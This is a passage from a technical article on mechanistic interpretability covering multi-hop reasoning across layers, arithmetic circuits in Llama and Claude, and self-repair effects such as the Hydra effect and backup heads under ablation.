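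Because the graph describes an approximation, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the features for Texas and for saying "Austin", but hardly affected a group of features that promotes capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened this general group and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

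The answer therefore depends on the state, as the two-step account predicts. But the steps are only partly ordered. Identifying the state and preparing to name a capital don't depend on each other, so the model can do them in either order or at the same time. The graph also doesn't assign each step to its own layers, because the researchers grouped the features by meaning.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step reasoning coexists with "shortcut" reasoning, which skips the intermediate step. The change to "Sacramento" doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value. This is a stronger intervention than removing them, and a strong intervention on one route can override the other. To measure the shortcut, an experimenter could hold the Texas features at their normal values,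 replace Dallas with Oakland, and check how far the probability of "Austin" falls.

The example shows that a large model can reason in two steps within a single pass, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from those successes.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

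In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order holds in longer chains. They used MQuAKE, a collection of questions with two to four hops that also records the intermediate answers. They examined Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an open 28-layer model from 2021, using the same Patchscopes settings as Biran and colleagues. Their main analysis covers questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and hop by hop. Llama 3 had 609 such questions with two hops, 330 with three and 275 with four, while GPT-J had 233, 133 and 42.

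On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer first became readable at the last token at layer 4.24 on average. The first bridge entity became readable later, at layer 5.61, at the end of the subject (the entity the question starts from). Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. On two-hop questions, the averages had the expected order, with the bridge entity at layer 4.61 and the answer at layer 10.11.

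If these layers were exact, the model could not have derived the answer from that bridge entity. This holds even though the two readings come from different positions, because an attention head in layer 5 can only read states that earlier layers produced. However, Patchscopes may be less sensitive at one of the positions. In the early layers, the state at the end of the subject probably still encodes mainly the subject's name, which could hide a bridge entity that is already there.

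The two averages also cover different sets of questions, because each includes only the questions where Patchscopes could read the relevant entity. Patchscopes could read both the first bridge entity and the answer in 116 of the 275 four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues also compared the two layers question by question in Llama 3. The last two columns of the following table are derived from their figures.

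| Hops | Questions with both readable | Answer first | Same layer | Bridge entity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 5.4% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 12.9% | 41.1% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 10.4% | 19.8% |

Two-hop questions show no inversion on average, but in more than a third of them the answer was readable first. With three hops, the two orders are about equally common, as they would be if the readings contained no information about order. With four hops, the inversion is too frequent to come from a few outliers or from sampling error (95% confidence interval 61% to 77%).

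A systematic error could still produce this result. Liu and colleagues warn that early states can make Patchscopes generate random text, which often mentions countries and cities and may include the right entity by chance. Each state gets 96 chances, because it is inserted into 32 layers with three continuations for each. If an unrelated state had a 0.5% chance of producing a particular country in one continuation, at least one of the 96 would name it 38% of the time. Entities with common names would then seem to appear early, whether or not the model had found them. In Llama 3, the answer to a four-hop question was even readable at the end of the subject at layer 4.64 on average, again before the first bridge entity.

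To reduce this noise, the researchers discarded the 90% of continuations least similar to the question. The gap between answer and bridge entity shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they did this across the whole dataset, and to 0.78 when they did it separately for each question. GPT-J showed no such gap. Its average layer for the answer was later than for the first bridge entity at every length, for example 9.47 against 5.37 with four hops, although this comparison includes at most 42 questions.

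An early answer could also be a guess from the wording. Asked for a country's official language, a model might produce "English" before it has identified the country. Selecting only correct answers makes lucky guesses more common in the sample. Liu and colleagues, unlike Biran and colleagues, did not remove guessable questions. The problem can be large. In one study that Pan and colleagues describe, accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three without direct shortcuts between subject and answer.

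### Whether the model uses the early answer

To find out whether later layers use the early answer, Liu and colleagues added an intervention. They distorted the subject's embedding with random noise and recorded the resulting states. They then copied these one at a time into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell:

effect(i, l) = P(normal run) − P(run with the distorted state at position i and layer l).

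In GPT-J, early-layer states at the end of the question had a larger effect than states at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, states at the end of the question had a much smaller effect than those at the subject. The inversion relative to the first bridge entity is therefore clearest in Llama 3, where the early states at the end matter less. Even in GPT-J, the effect shows only that these states carry useful information about the subject. That information could be the answer, a bridge entity or the subject's name.

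Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that attention in deeper layers selects the relevant ones. The early answer then works like a hunch, which can influence the final choice without taking part in the lookups. They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes,

P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question),

where one route goes hop by hop and another recalls the answer directly. They also explain back-patching in these terms, because inserting a late state early gives the model a stronger hunch.

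Ordered steps are still possible under this account. On the hop-by-hop route, each lookup depends on the one before it. The direct route has no intermediate result to place in order. If both routes are active, the answer can become readable early through direct recall and gain most of its probability later through the lookups. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the first layer where the answer is readable whether the model also used the bridge entity. To find out, they would have to change the bridge entity in a middle layer and check whether the answer changes to match.

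### Late layers that hardly depend on one another

Another way to study order is to ignore what the layers represent and measure whether they depend on one another. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts skipped one layer at a time and recorded what the later layers added to the residual stream. If Δ(l) is the normal contribution of layer l and Δ′(l) its contribution when the model skips an earlier layer s, the dependence is

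D(s, l) = ‖Δ(l) − Δ′(l)‖ / ‖Δ(l)‖.

A value of 0 means that layer l adds exactly the same thing with or without layer s. The researchers took the largest value over all positions and prompts so that a dependence would count even if it mattered only occasionally.

In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten grade-school maths problems, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the contributions of later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Skipping a layer in the second half still affected the model's prediction at the same position, but it had minimal effect on later positions, except for a few layers near the top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers mostly refine the probabilities of the next token, each largely on its own. So if a model computes ordered steps, most of them should take place in the first half of its layers.

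Weak dependence also explains why some layers can change places. Suppose two neighbouring layers add f(r) and g(r) when they receive the state r. Their combined result in each order is

f first: r + f(r) + g(r + f(r)),
g first: r + g(r) + f(r + g(r)).

Swapping two neighbouring layers gives nearly the same result if neither layer's contribution changes much when the other has run first. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which models tolerated such swaps almost everywhere except in the first and last layers. This rules out a strict step-by-step order between those neighbours, but not between layers that are far apart. If a model finds Lennon around layer 9 and Ono around layer 14, it can still do so if layers 9 and 10 are swapped.

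Mathematics is an exception to this robustness. Csordás and colleagues cite a study in which removing half of a model's layers did little harm to its performance on a broad test of knowledge, but more to its performance on maths. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also reports that early layers matter most for retrieving facts, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning. These results show that the later layers are necessary for such tasks, but not that they compute one step after another. A single wrong digit can ruin a calculation, so maths may be sensitive to missing layers even if the layers all work in parallel. The weak dependence among late layers in Llama 3.1 70B was also found on maths problems.

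In Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, the early layers seemed to make little use of what other early layers had computed at earlier positions. The model began to combine information across positions only at around layer 40, and a single layer collected most of it. This resembles a parallel stage followed by a combining stage, with a sharper boundary than in the Llama models.

The small effect of late layers on later computation may have little to do with reasoning steps. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar skipping test to seven families of models trained on protein sequences. Late layers again had little effect in most families, and the pattern was usually clearer in larger models. These models don't answer chained questions, so the pattern may come from the architecture or from training to predict tokens in general.

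### Whether more steps need more layers

If a model worked through the hops in order, a longer chain might be expected to extend into deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l).

Here e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions, and both sums run over all layers. In a network with four layers whose effects are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If the order of the effects is reversed, the score rises to 3. The researchers used 20 questions for each number of hops in MQuAKE and for each difficulty level in a set of maths problems. The score did not increase with the number of hops or the difficulty level.

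This result is evidence against the idea that additional steps use deeper layers, but the score can fail to show that steps happen in order. Suppose a two-hop question uses layers 10 and 20, and a four-hop question uses layers 10, 13, 17 and 20, with each layer weighted equally. The average layer is 15 for both, although the four-hop question has twice as many ordered lookups. The score also counts only effects on later positions, so it can miss a lookup at the position that produces the answer.

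Csordás and colleagues also examined individual questions with a method they call residual erasure, which replaces the state at one position and layer with an uninformative average to see whether the answer changes. A model that added 2, 3 and 4 in order might need the 4 until a deeper layer than the 2. In Llama 3.1, however, all the numbers in an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of the network, then stopped mattering together. The researchers take this as a sign that the model does not build later steps on earlier ones.

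However, erasing a number only reveals when the other positions stop reading it. Mamidanna and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the numbers reach the last position within two layers. After that, erasing them at their original positions can't affect the answer, even if the model still has to add them one by one at the last position.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similarly constant depth in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures is the layer where contributions change from mostly erasing existing information to mostly strengthening it. In the 64-layer base model, this was layer 43 for everyday language questions and layer 46 for both grade-school and competition maths. Further training on long written reasoning did not push the transition deeper. But the three tasks differ in much more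 than the number of steps, and Hu and colleagues call their measures somewhat unstable. For one small model, another measure gave layers 20, 1 and 24 for the three tasks.

Training can change how a model uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch on arithmetic, and all of them used more depth for later steps, although the researchers judged this from individual examples. The effect was strongest in a design that applies the same layer weights repeatedly. Such a model can use a fact or an operation at any depth, whereas an ordinary transformer has to store it again in a later layer if the second step needs it. Biran and colleagues suspected that this limitation was behind late hops. Training the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B further on arithmetic increased the overall measure of depth, but in individual examples the change affected only the last one or two tokens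 before the answer.

### A controlled test with family stories

Many of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the tasks differ. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, therefore varied only the length of the chain. Their stories state between 2 and 10 family relations, such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model must complete a final sentence about how two of the people are related. The answer is always a single token, so the model does the whole computation before it writes anything.

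Curth and colleagues first applied the logit lens at the last token. In their largest pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The result in the largest models partly contradicts the constant depth that Csordás, Hu and their colleagues found. Curth and colleagues suspect that the earlier measures did not detect the difference because they averaged over many answer tokens and defined difficulty more loosely.

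A late rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model has just completed the last step. It could also find the answer equally early in both cases but take longer to become confident about a hard one. Curth and colleagues therefore changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and restored the original state at a single position and layer. The share of the original prediction that comes back is

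recovery = (m(restored) − m(changed)) / (m(original) − m(changed)),

where m is the model's preference for the original answer over the new one. Negative values count as zero. When restoring the relation word no longer helps, the model has already passed its information on. When restoring only the last token is enough, all the relevant information has arrived there.

In most of the pretrained models, information left the relation words in earlier layers when the story was longer. It also reached the last token earlier on average, but not in stories with more varied relations. The order of arrival varied between models, though in most of them information from the story's last relation arrived last.

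The researchers also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they adjusted all the weights, accuracy rose in later layers for longer chains, as the stepwise account predicts. When they adjusted only some of the attention weights, accuracy rose at about the same depth for every chain length. Both groups of models solved new stories of the lengths they had seen in training, so models can succeed at the task without accuracy rising in later layers for longer chains.

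In the fully adjusted models, information about the final relation reached the last token earliest, and information about the first relation reached it latest. This looks like a backward order, but it could also result from combining relations while reading. The models passed information about early relations through the names and words in between, so information about the first relation had the farthest to travel. Either order would work for the task, because composing family relations is associative, like the operations in the section on parallel computation.

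All the language models in these experiments date from before 2026, and the largest that Curth and colleagues tested has 14 billion parameters. Larger and newer models may use their depth differently, especially since the differences between short and long chains were clearest in the largest pretrained models in the study.

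## Why removing one step may change little: summed contributions and self-repair

If a network can add three numbers only by first computing P = X + Y, replacing P with its average, 11, should make the answer wrong except when X + Y is 11, which is true of 10% of inputs. In real networks, removing a part that seems essential often does much less damage. The answer may be a sum of many small contributions, none of them indispensable, which would contradict the claim that the network relies on a few variables. Or later components may compensate for the missing part, which would cast doubt on the claim that the network can't bypass a variable.

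Researchers usually measure both effects in logits, the scores a language model gives possible next tokens before converting the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 makes that token about 2.7 times as probable relative to any other token. Every attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream so, apart from a rescaling at the end, each also adds its own amount to every logit.

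### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3 8B that solve prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on another arithmetic prompt and kept those that mattered. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Each head shared by all four operations copies one number or the operator to the last position. From layer 16 on, the MLPs at that position produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with averages, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer.

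The output of an MLP is itself a sum over its neurons,

m = Σ h(n) v(n),

where h(n) is the strength of neuron n's response to the input and v(n) is a fixed vector that raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high performance. Over 16 layers, this makes 3,200 neurons for each operation.

Nikankin and colleagues compared each neuron's responses with a list of simple rules, such as responding when the result lies in a certain range, when a number leaves a certain remainder or has a certain digit in a certain place, or when the two operands are equal. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule applied to at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. By this standard, 91% of the neurons followed at least one rule. For "226 − 68 =", a neuron in layer 24 promotes numbers between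 150 and 180. Each such neuron also promotes many wrong numbers, but 158 receives the most support when the neurons' contributions are added. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics.

Removing one rule may change little. As a simplified example, suppose each of four rules adds 2 to the logit of every number that fits it: "between 150 and 180", "between 140 and 160", "the tens digit is 5" and "the last digit is 8".

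| Rules removed | Score of 158 | Best score of any other number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 |
| Between 150 and 180 | 6 | 4 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 6 | 4 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Last digit is 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Both ranges | 4 | 4 |

Three of the four rules can each be removed alone without changing the answer. Nothing here compensates for the missing rule, because the remaining rules add exactly what they added before, and their sum is still enough.

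Ablations in Llama 3 8B gave similar results. When the researchers silenced all neurons of one rule type, accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues say so much accuracy remained because some neurons don't respond to every prompt their rule covers, and because the model also uses other types of rule on every prompt. In a second experiment, they chose which neurons to silence separately for each prompt, from all the rules that applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer from the applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero.

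Llama 3 8B's mistakes also look like the result of a sum that comes out slightly too low. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, but together those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer.

The school method for 226 − 68 subtracts 8 from 16 and records a borrow from the tens, an intermediate result that none of these rules resembles. Losing that record would always turn 158 into 168. A researcher who looked for the borrow in Llama might not find it anywhere, and silencing any one group of neurons would not produce this specific error.

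### Two inexact results that fix one answer

Anthropic's researchers found a few larger contributions when they traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" through Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path handles the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. A second path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Both paths then promote the answer 95.

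Neither result is sufficient alone. The last digit leaves 85, 95 and 105 open, and the estimate leaves open every number in the low nineties. But numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so at most one of them can lie within less than 5 of the estimate. Here that number is 95, which is 3 away from 92, while 85 is 7 away. In general,

sum = the number closest to the estimate that has the right last digit,

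and this is exact whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

The estimate also makes the carry unnecessary. In the school method, 6 + 9 = 15 carries a 1 to the tens column, and without it the answer would be 85. Haiku's estimate already includes the full size of both numbers, so nothing has to be carried from the last digits. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. A hypothesis based on that explanation would have included a carry variable that the traced paths do not need.

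To test the two paths, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. This is weak evidence for separate paths, because the school method would also give 98 if the 6 became a 9. Stronger evidence came from suppressing the feature for the combination of 6 and 9, which spread the output over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the estimate remained and the exact last digit was gone.

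The two paths can run at the same time, but each has an internal order. An ordinary neuron adds up what it receives about the two numbers, f(a) + g(b), and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. No such neuron can respond to exactly the pairs that sum to 5, because

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].

Suppose a neuron adds a separate contribution from each number and responds when the total exceeds a threshold. If it responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four contributions. A network of such neurons therefore needs an intermediate stage to get from the separate numbers to a property of their sum. The features for combinations such as "6 and 9" form this stage.

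### Sums on several circles at once

Other evidence suggests a more systematic method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which winds around several circles as the numbers grow. They proposed that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much as you would add hours on a clock.

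*Arithmetic in the Wild* traced this kind of computation to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents a number n on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle with period T, n lies at the angle 360° × n/T, so its position gives the remainder of n after division by T. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same research by the company where much of it took place, explains the method with 6 + 8. The model adds the remainders on each circle separately:

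| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180° |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 72° |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 36° |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 18° |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 7.2° |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 3.6° |

The largest circle alone could in principle identify any sum below 100. But 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could confuse them. They are on opposite sides of the smallest circle. Goodfire suggests that the small circles are there to correct this imprecision, but calls the question open.

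An idealised version shows what happens when one circle is missing. Suppose the network scores each candidate n by how close it lies to the true sum s on every circle:

score(n) = Σ cos(360° × (n − s)/T), summed over the six periods.

For s = 14, the number 14 scores 6, and no other number below 100 scores more than 3.5. If the circle of period 2 is removed, 14 scores 5, and the next-highest scores are those of 13 and 15, which rise from 3.06 to 4.06. The right answer still scores highest, but its lead over its neighbours is smaller. The researchers observed this pattern when they silenced the two neurons in Llama that handle odd and even sums, and probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

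Silencing all the circles' neurons together had a much larger effect. The search found 28 of these neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, in separate groups for the six periods. Silencing all 28 reduced accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Silencing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP instead left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors involved two large numbers. The search may have missed some neurons for the larger periods.

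Llama's neurons can combine two numbers within one layer because each neuron multiplies two quantities, its factors, instead of only adding them. Multiplication helps because a few products of functions of the separate numbers can add up to a function of their sum, as in the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. In plain addition, both factors depend on both numbers.

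These questions also show that a parallel computation can be one step in a longer sequence. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. The answer 114 is consistent with the circles, none of which distinguishes numbers 100 apart. Even when the model got a month question wrong, copying revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. The steps "add, then convert to a month" therefore describe the model reasonably well, although it doesn't add digit by digit with carries.

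### Heuristics or an exact parallel method

The two accounts of arithmetic in Llama partly describe the same thing. A neuron on the circle of period 10 responds to every number with a certain last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would record it as a digit rule. Neurons on the largest circles respond to a range of neighbouring numbers, so they would look like range rules. As with the carry circuit in the section on parallel computation, the question is whether one rule generates all the parts and whether the parts cover every input.

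For the 28 neurons in layer 18, the answer to the first part is close to yes. "Add the angles on each circle" describes all the groups, and the same neurons serve numbers, months, weekdays and hours. If implemented perfectly, the method would give the exact sum for every pair of numbers that total less than 100. The model's errors don't rule this out, because an exact method can fail if the angles are slightly wrong.

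The circles explain the rest of the circuit less well. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in layer 29 that responds to subtraction results divisible by 8, but none of the six circles has a period of 8. They regard the circles as only part of the mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for sums that start with certain digits are also hard to describe in terms of circles. The steering experiments in *Arithmetic in the Wild* needed ten times the circles' natural strength to redirect the answer, which suggests that the circles do not control the output alone.

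Llama most plausibly has a nearly exact parallel core for addition, plus many other rules that improve its result or sometimes make it worse. The findings might differ for models that receive numbers digit by digit. Llama receives 226 as one token, so the input has no separate columns to work through.

### The Hydra effect

In the examples so far, removing one contribution leaves the others unchanged. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that the others can also change. The researchers tested a 32-layer language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks for the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's original top answer.

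They distinguish two effects of such a replacement. The total effect lets all later layers respond to the change. The direct effect holds later layers at their normal outputs and so includes only what the layer itself adds to the answer:

TE = logit(layer replaced, later layers respond) − logit(normal run),
DE = logit(layer replaced, later layers held fixed) − logit(normal run).

If the final rescaling is also held fixed, the difference between the two is the compensation, which is the change in what all later components add:

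TE = DE + CE, where CE = Σ [contribution of j after replacement − contribution of j before].

For example, suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball". Replacing its output gives a direct effect of −2.0. If the later layers then add 1.4 more than before, the total effect is only −0.6, and the network has made up for 70% of the loss. This is roughly the share that McGrath and colleagues measured in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. For replacements at layer 23, the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the compensation, which measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the logit it restored.

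Some of the compensation came from other attention layers. For example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading answer. They lowered it less when that answer had less support. At layer 23, these MLPs accounted for almost all of the compensation.

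Cancellation and substitution can both leave a network's output unchanged when a component is removed, so a single removal can't tell them apart. Suppose the output is y = x + f, where x is the component under study and normally equals the input u. If f is always −x, it cancels x, and y is 0 with or without x. If f is 0 when x is present and u when x is missing, it substitutes for x, and y is u in both cases. The component x determines the normal output only in the network with the substitute.

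The experiment measures support for the final answer. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the later layers also replace other information the missing layer would have provided. A network that still answers 9 after losing P might have computed P again elsewhere or found the 9 without P.

### Where the compensation comes from

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

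self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several families of models, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete and very uneven. The loss of the same head could be repaired almost fully on one token and hardly at all on the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so removing the head improved the prediction.

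Part of this has nothing to do with substitutes. Before a language model computes its logits, it divides the final state by a factor S that depends on the state's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so S falls to a lower value S′ and every remaining contribution counts for more. For a head whose output only reaches the final state,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the direct effect.

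If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the scale ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this number as a rough guide. The effect was strongest when they replaced a head's output with zeros, which is a reason to prefer realistic replacement values or to hold the scale fixed.

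A second cause is that some components normally work against the answer and stop doing so when a head is removed. This effect has been traced to small groups of neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, removing the head also removes the neuron's response. The logit then falls by only 0.3x, rather than the x that the head contributes directly. The neurons responsible varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

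Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more general explanation. The current state may be a draft of the answer, with each layer reducing whatever error remains. A later head that can do the same job as an earlier one would then do it only if the earlier head is missing. In the best-known example, GPT-2 small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, copy the name. When researchers remove them, several backup heads copy it instead, and on other texts those backups copy names even when nothing has been removed. On this view, a step doesn't belong to one component in one layer. The hypothesis doesn't explain every case, because other heads do not seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

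### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether the backups switch on at all. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that the compensating components always work against the answer, and that an ablation only releases them. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict.

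The researchers changed these neurons by degrees. At λ = 1 they have their normal value, at λ = −1 the value they have for the partner statement, and at λ = 0 a value halfway between, which contains no information about the verdict. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. The contributions fitted a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes independently of the altered neurons and γ is its response to them. A backup that switches on would stay at its resting value until the signal was weak enough and then rise. Suppose instead that own = 0 and γ = −2. The component contributes −2 in the normal run and 0 when the signal is gone. An experimenter who compares only these two points sees a gain of 2 and may conclude that the component has taken over a job.

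Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which acted as counterweights, and positive for the other 16, which passed the signal on. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at half strength well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91). In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. The proportion of counterweights may be lower elsewhere, because the researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

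Counterweights probably don't explain all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separately measures the recovery due to reduced suppression by heads known to suppress repeated words and the recovery due to all other components. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the network recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from the other components. With twenty or more heads removed, the other components contributed at least twice as much as the reduced suppression. But they may include unidentified counterweights.

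Two findings suggest that the compensation is not just a side effect of a crude intervention. The same study found compensation in Pythia-410M after storing the weights of some heads at very low precision, which degrades the heads but leaves them active. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image model with random disturbances of the same size, and found that the compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not only on how much the state had changed.

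### Removing two parts together

A single removal cannot separate these possibilities, but removing two components both separately and together often can. Let the loss be the fall in the right answer's lead over one fixed rival, measured in logits. The interaction between components A and B is

I(A, B) = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B).

The table shows four invented networks in which the right answer normally leads by 4.

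| How A and B work together | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: each adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Single route: A computes a result that only B uses | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Backup: A adds 4, and B adds 3 if A is missing | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Counterweight: A adds 6, and B takes away a third of that | 4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

If two components lie on a single route, removing either one eliminates the whole lead, and removing the other as well makes no further difference. If their contributions are summed, removing both causes a loss equal to the sum of the separate losses. If one component is a backup for A, removing it has no effect unless A is also removed. The interaction is then positive, meaning that removing both causes a larger loss than the two separate losses combined. A counterweight also gives a positive interaction, but removing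 it alone improves the answer.

Two rules whose contributions simply add can look like backups for each other if we measure only accuracy. In the example with four rules for 158, removing either range rule leaves the answer unchanged, and removing both produces a tie. But the logit of 158 falls by 2 when either rule is removed and by 4 when both are, so their contributions add.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, applied this reasoning to the name movers in GPT-2 small. The right name normally leads by 2.57 logits, and removing the three name movers reduced that lead by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would have concluded that the name movers, which normally copy the name, hardly matter.

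Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a component's activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone from the intact network can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore removes the known components first and looks for others whose importance grows as a result. Given a known backup and any other head in GPT-2 small, the method ranks the backup higher in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact network. The figure fell to 40% when they first removed three different heads that mattered about as much for the task, so the result was specific to the name movers. In another test, they removed the name movers and held the heads the method had found at their original outputs. The right name's lead then fell sharply, which shows that these heads' response normally preserves it after the name movers are gone.

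The opposite experiment starts with a damaged network and restores one component at a time. With both components missing, restoring B alone recovers 2 logits in the sum, 3 in the backup network and none on the single route. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the sum an ADDER gate, the single route an AND gate and the backup an OR gate. It proves that damaging an intact network finds every part of the AND and ADDER gates but can miss parts of OR gates, while restoring a damaged network finds every part of the OR and ADDER gates but can miss parts of AND gates.

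Suppose that ablating P in the three-number sum leaves most answers right. An experimenter could next block the last position from receiving X and Y directly, first with P intact and then with P ablated. If both routes normally contribute, blocking the direct one should reduce the right answer's lead even with P intact, and the claim that everything passes through P is false. This seems to be the case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a direct route seems to contribute alongside the two-hop lookup. If blocking the direct route matters only when P is ablated, the route is a backup, and P may still carry everything from X and Y when the network is undamaged.

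An interchange intervention on P is less likely to activate such a backup, because it replaces P's value instead of removing it. If later heads respond to a missing result, they should remain inactive when P changes from 5 to 6. A counterweight would still respond, because its contribution varies in proportion to the signal, so the shift from 9 to 10 could look weaker than P's direct contribution would suggest.

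## Passing the test without computing the steps

Swapping P can change the answer from 9 to 10 every time even if the network does not add X and Y first, because the score depends on the alignment as well as on the network. A flexible alignment can do part of the computation itself, or connect parts of the network that normally do not interact. The trivial model gets a perfect score because it specifies too little, but a hypothesis with definite steps can also get one in a network that does not compute those steps.

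### Any algorithm in any network

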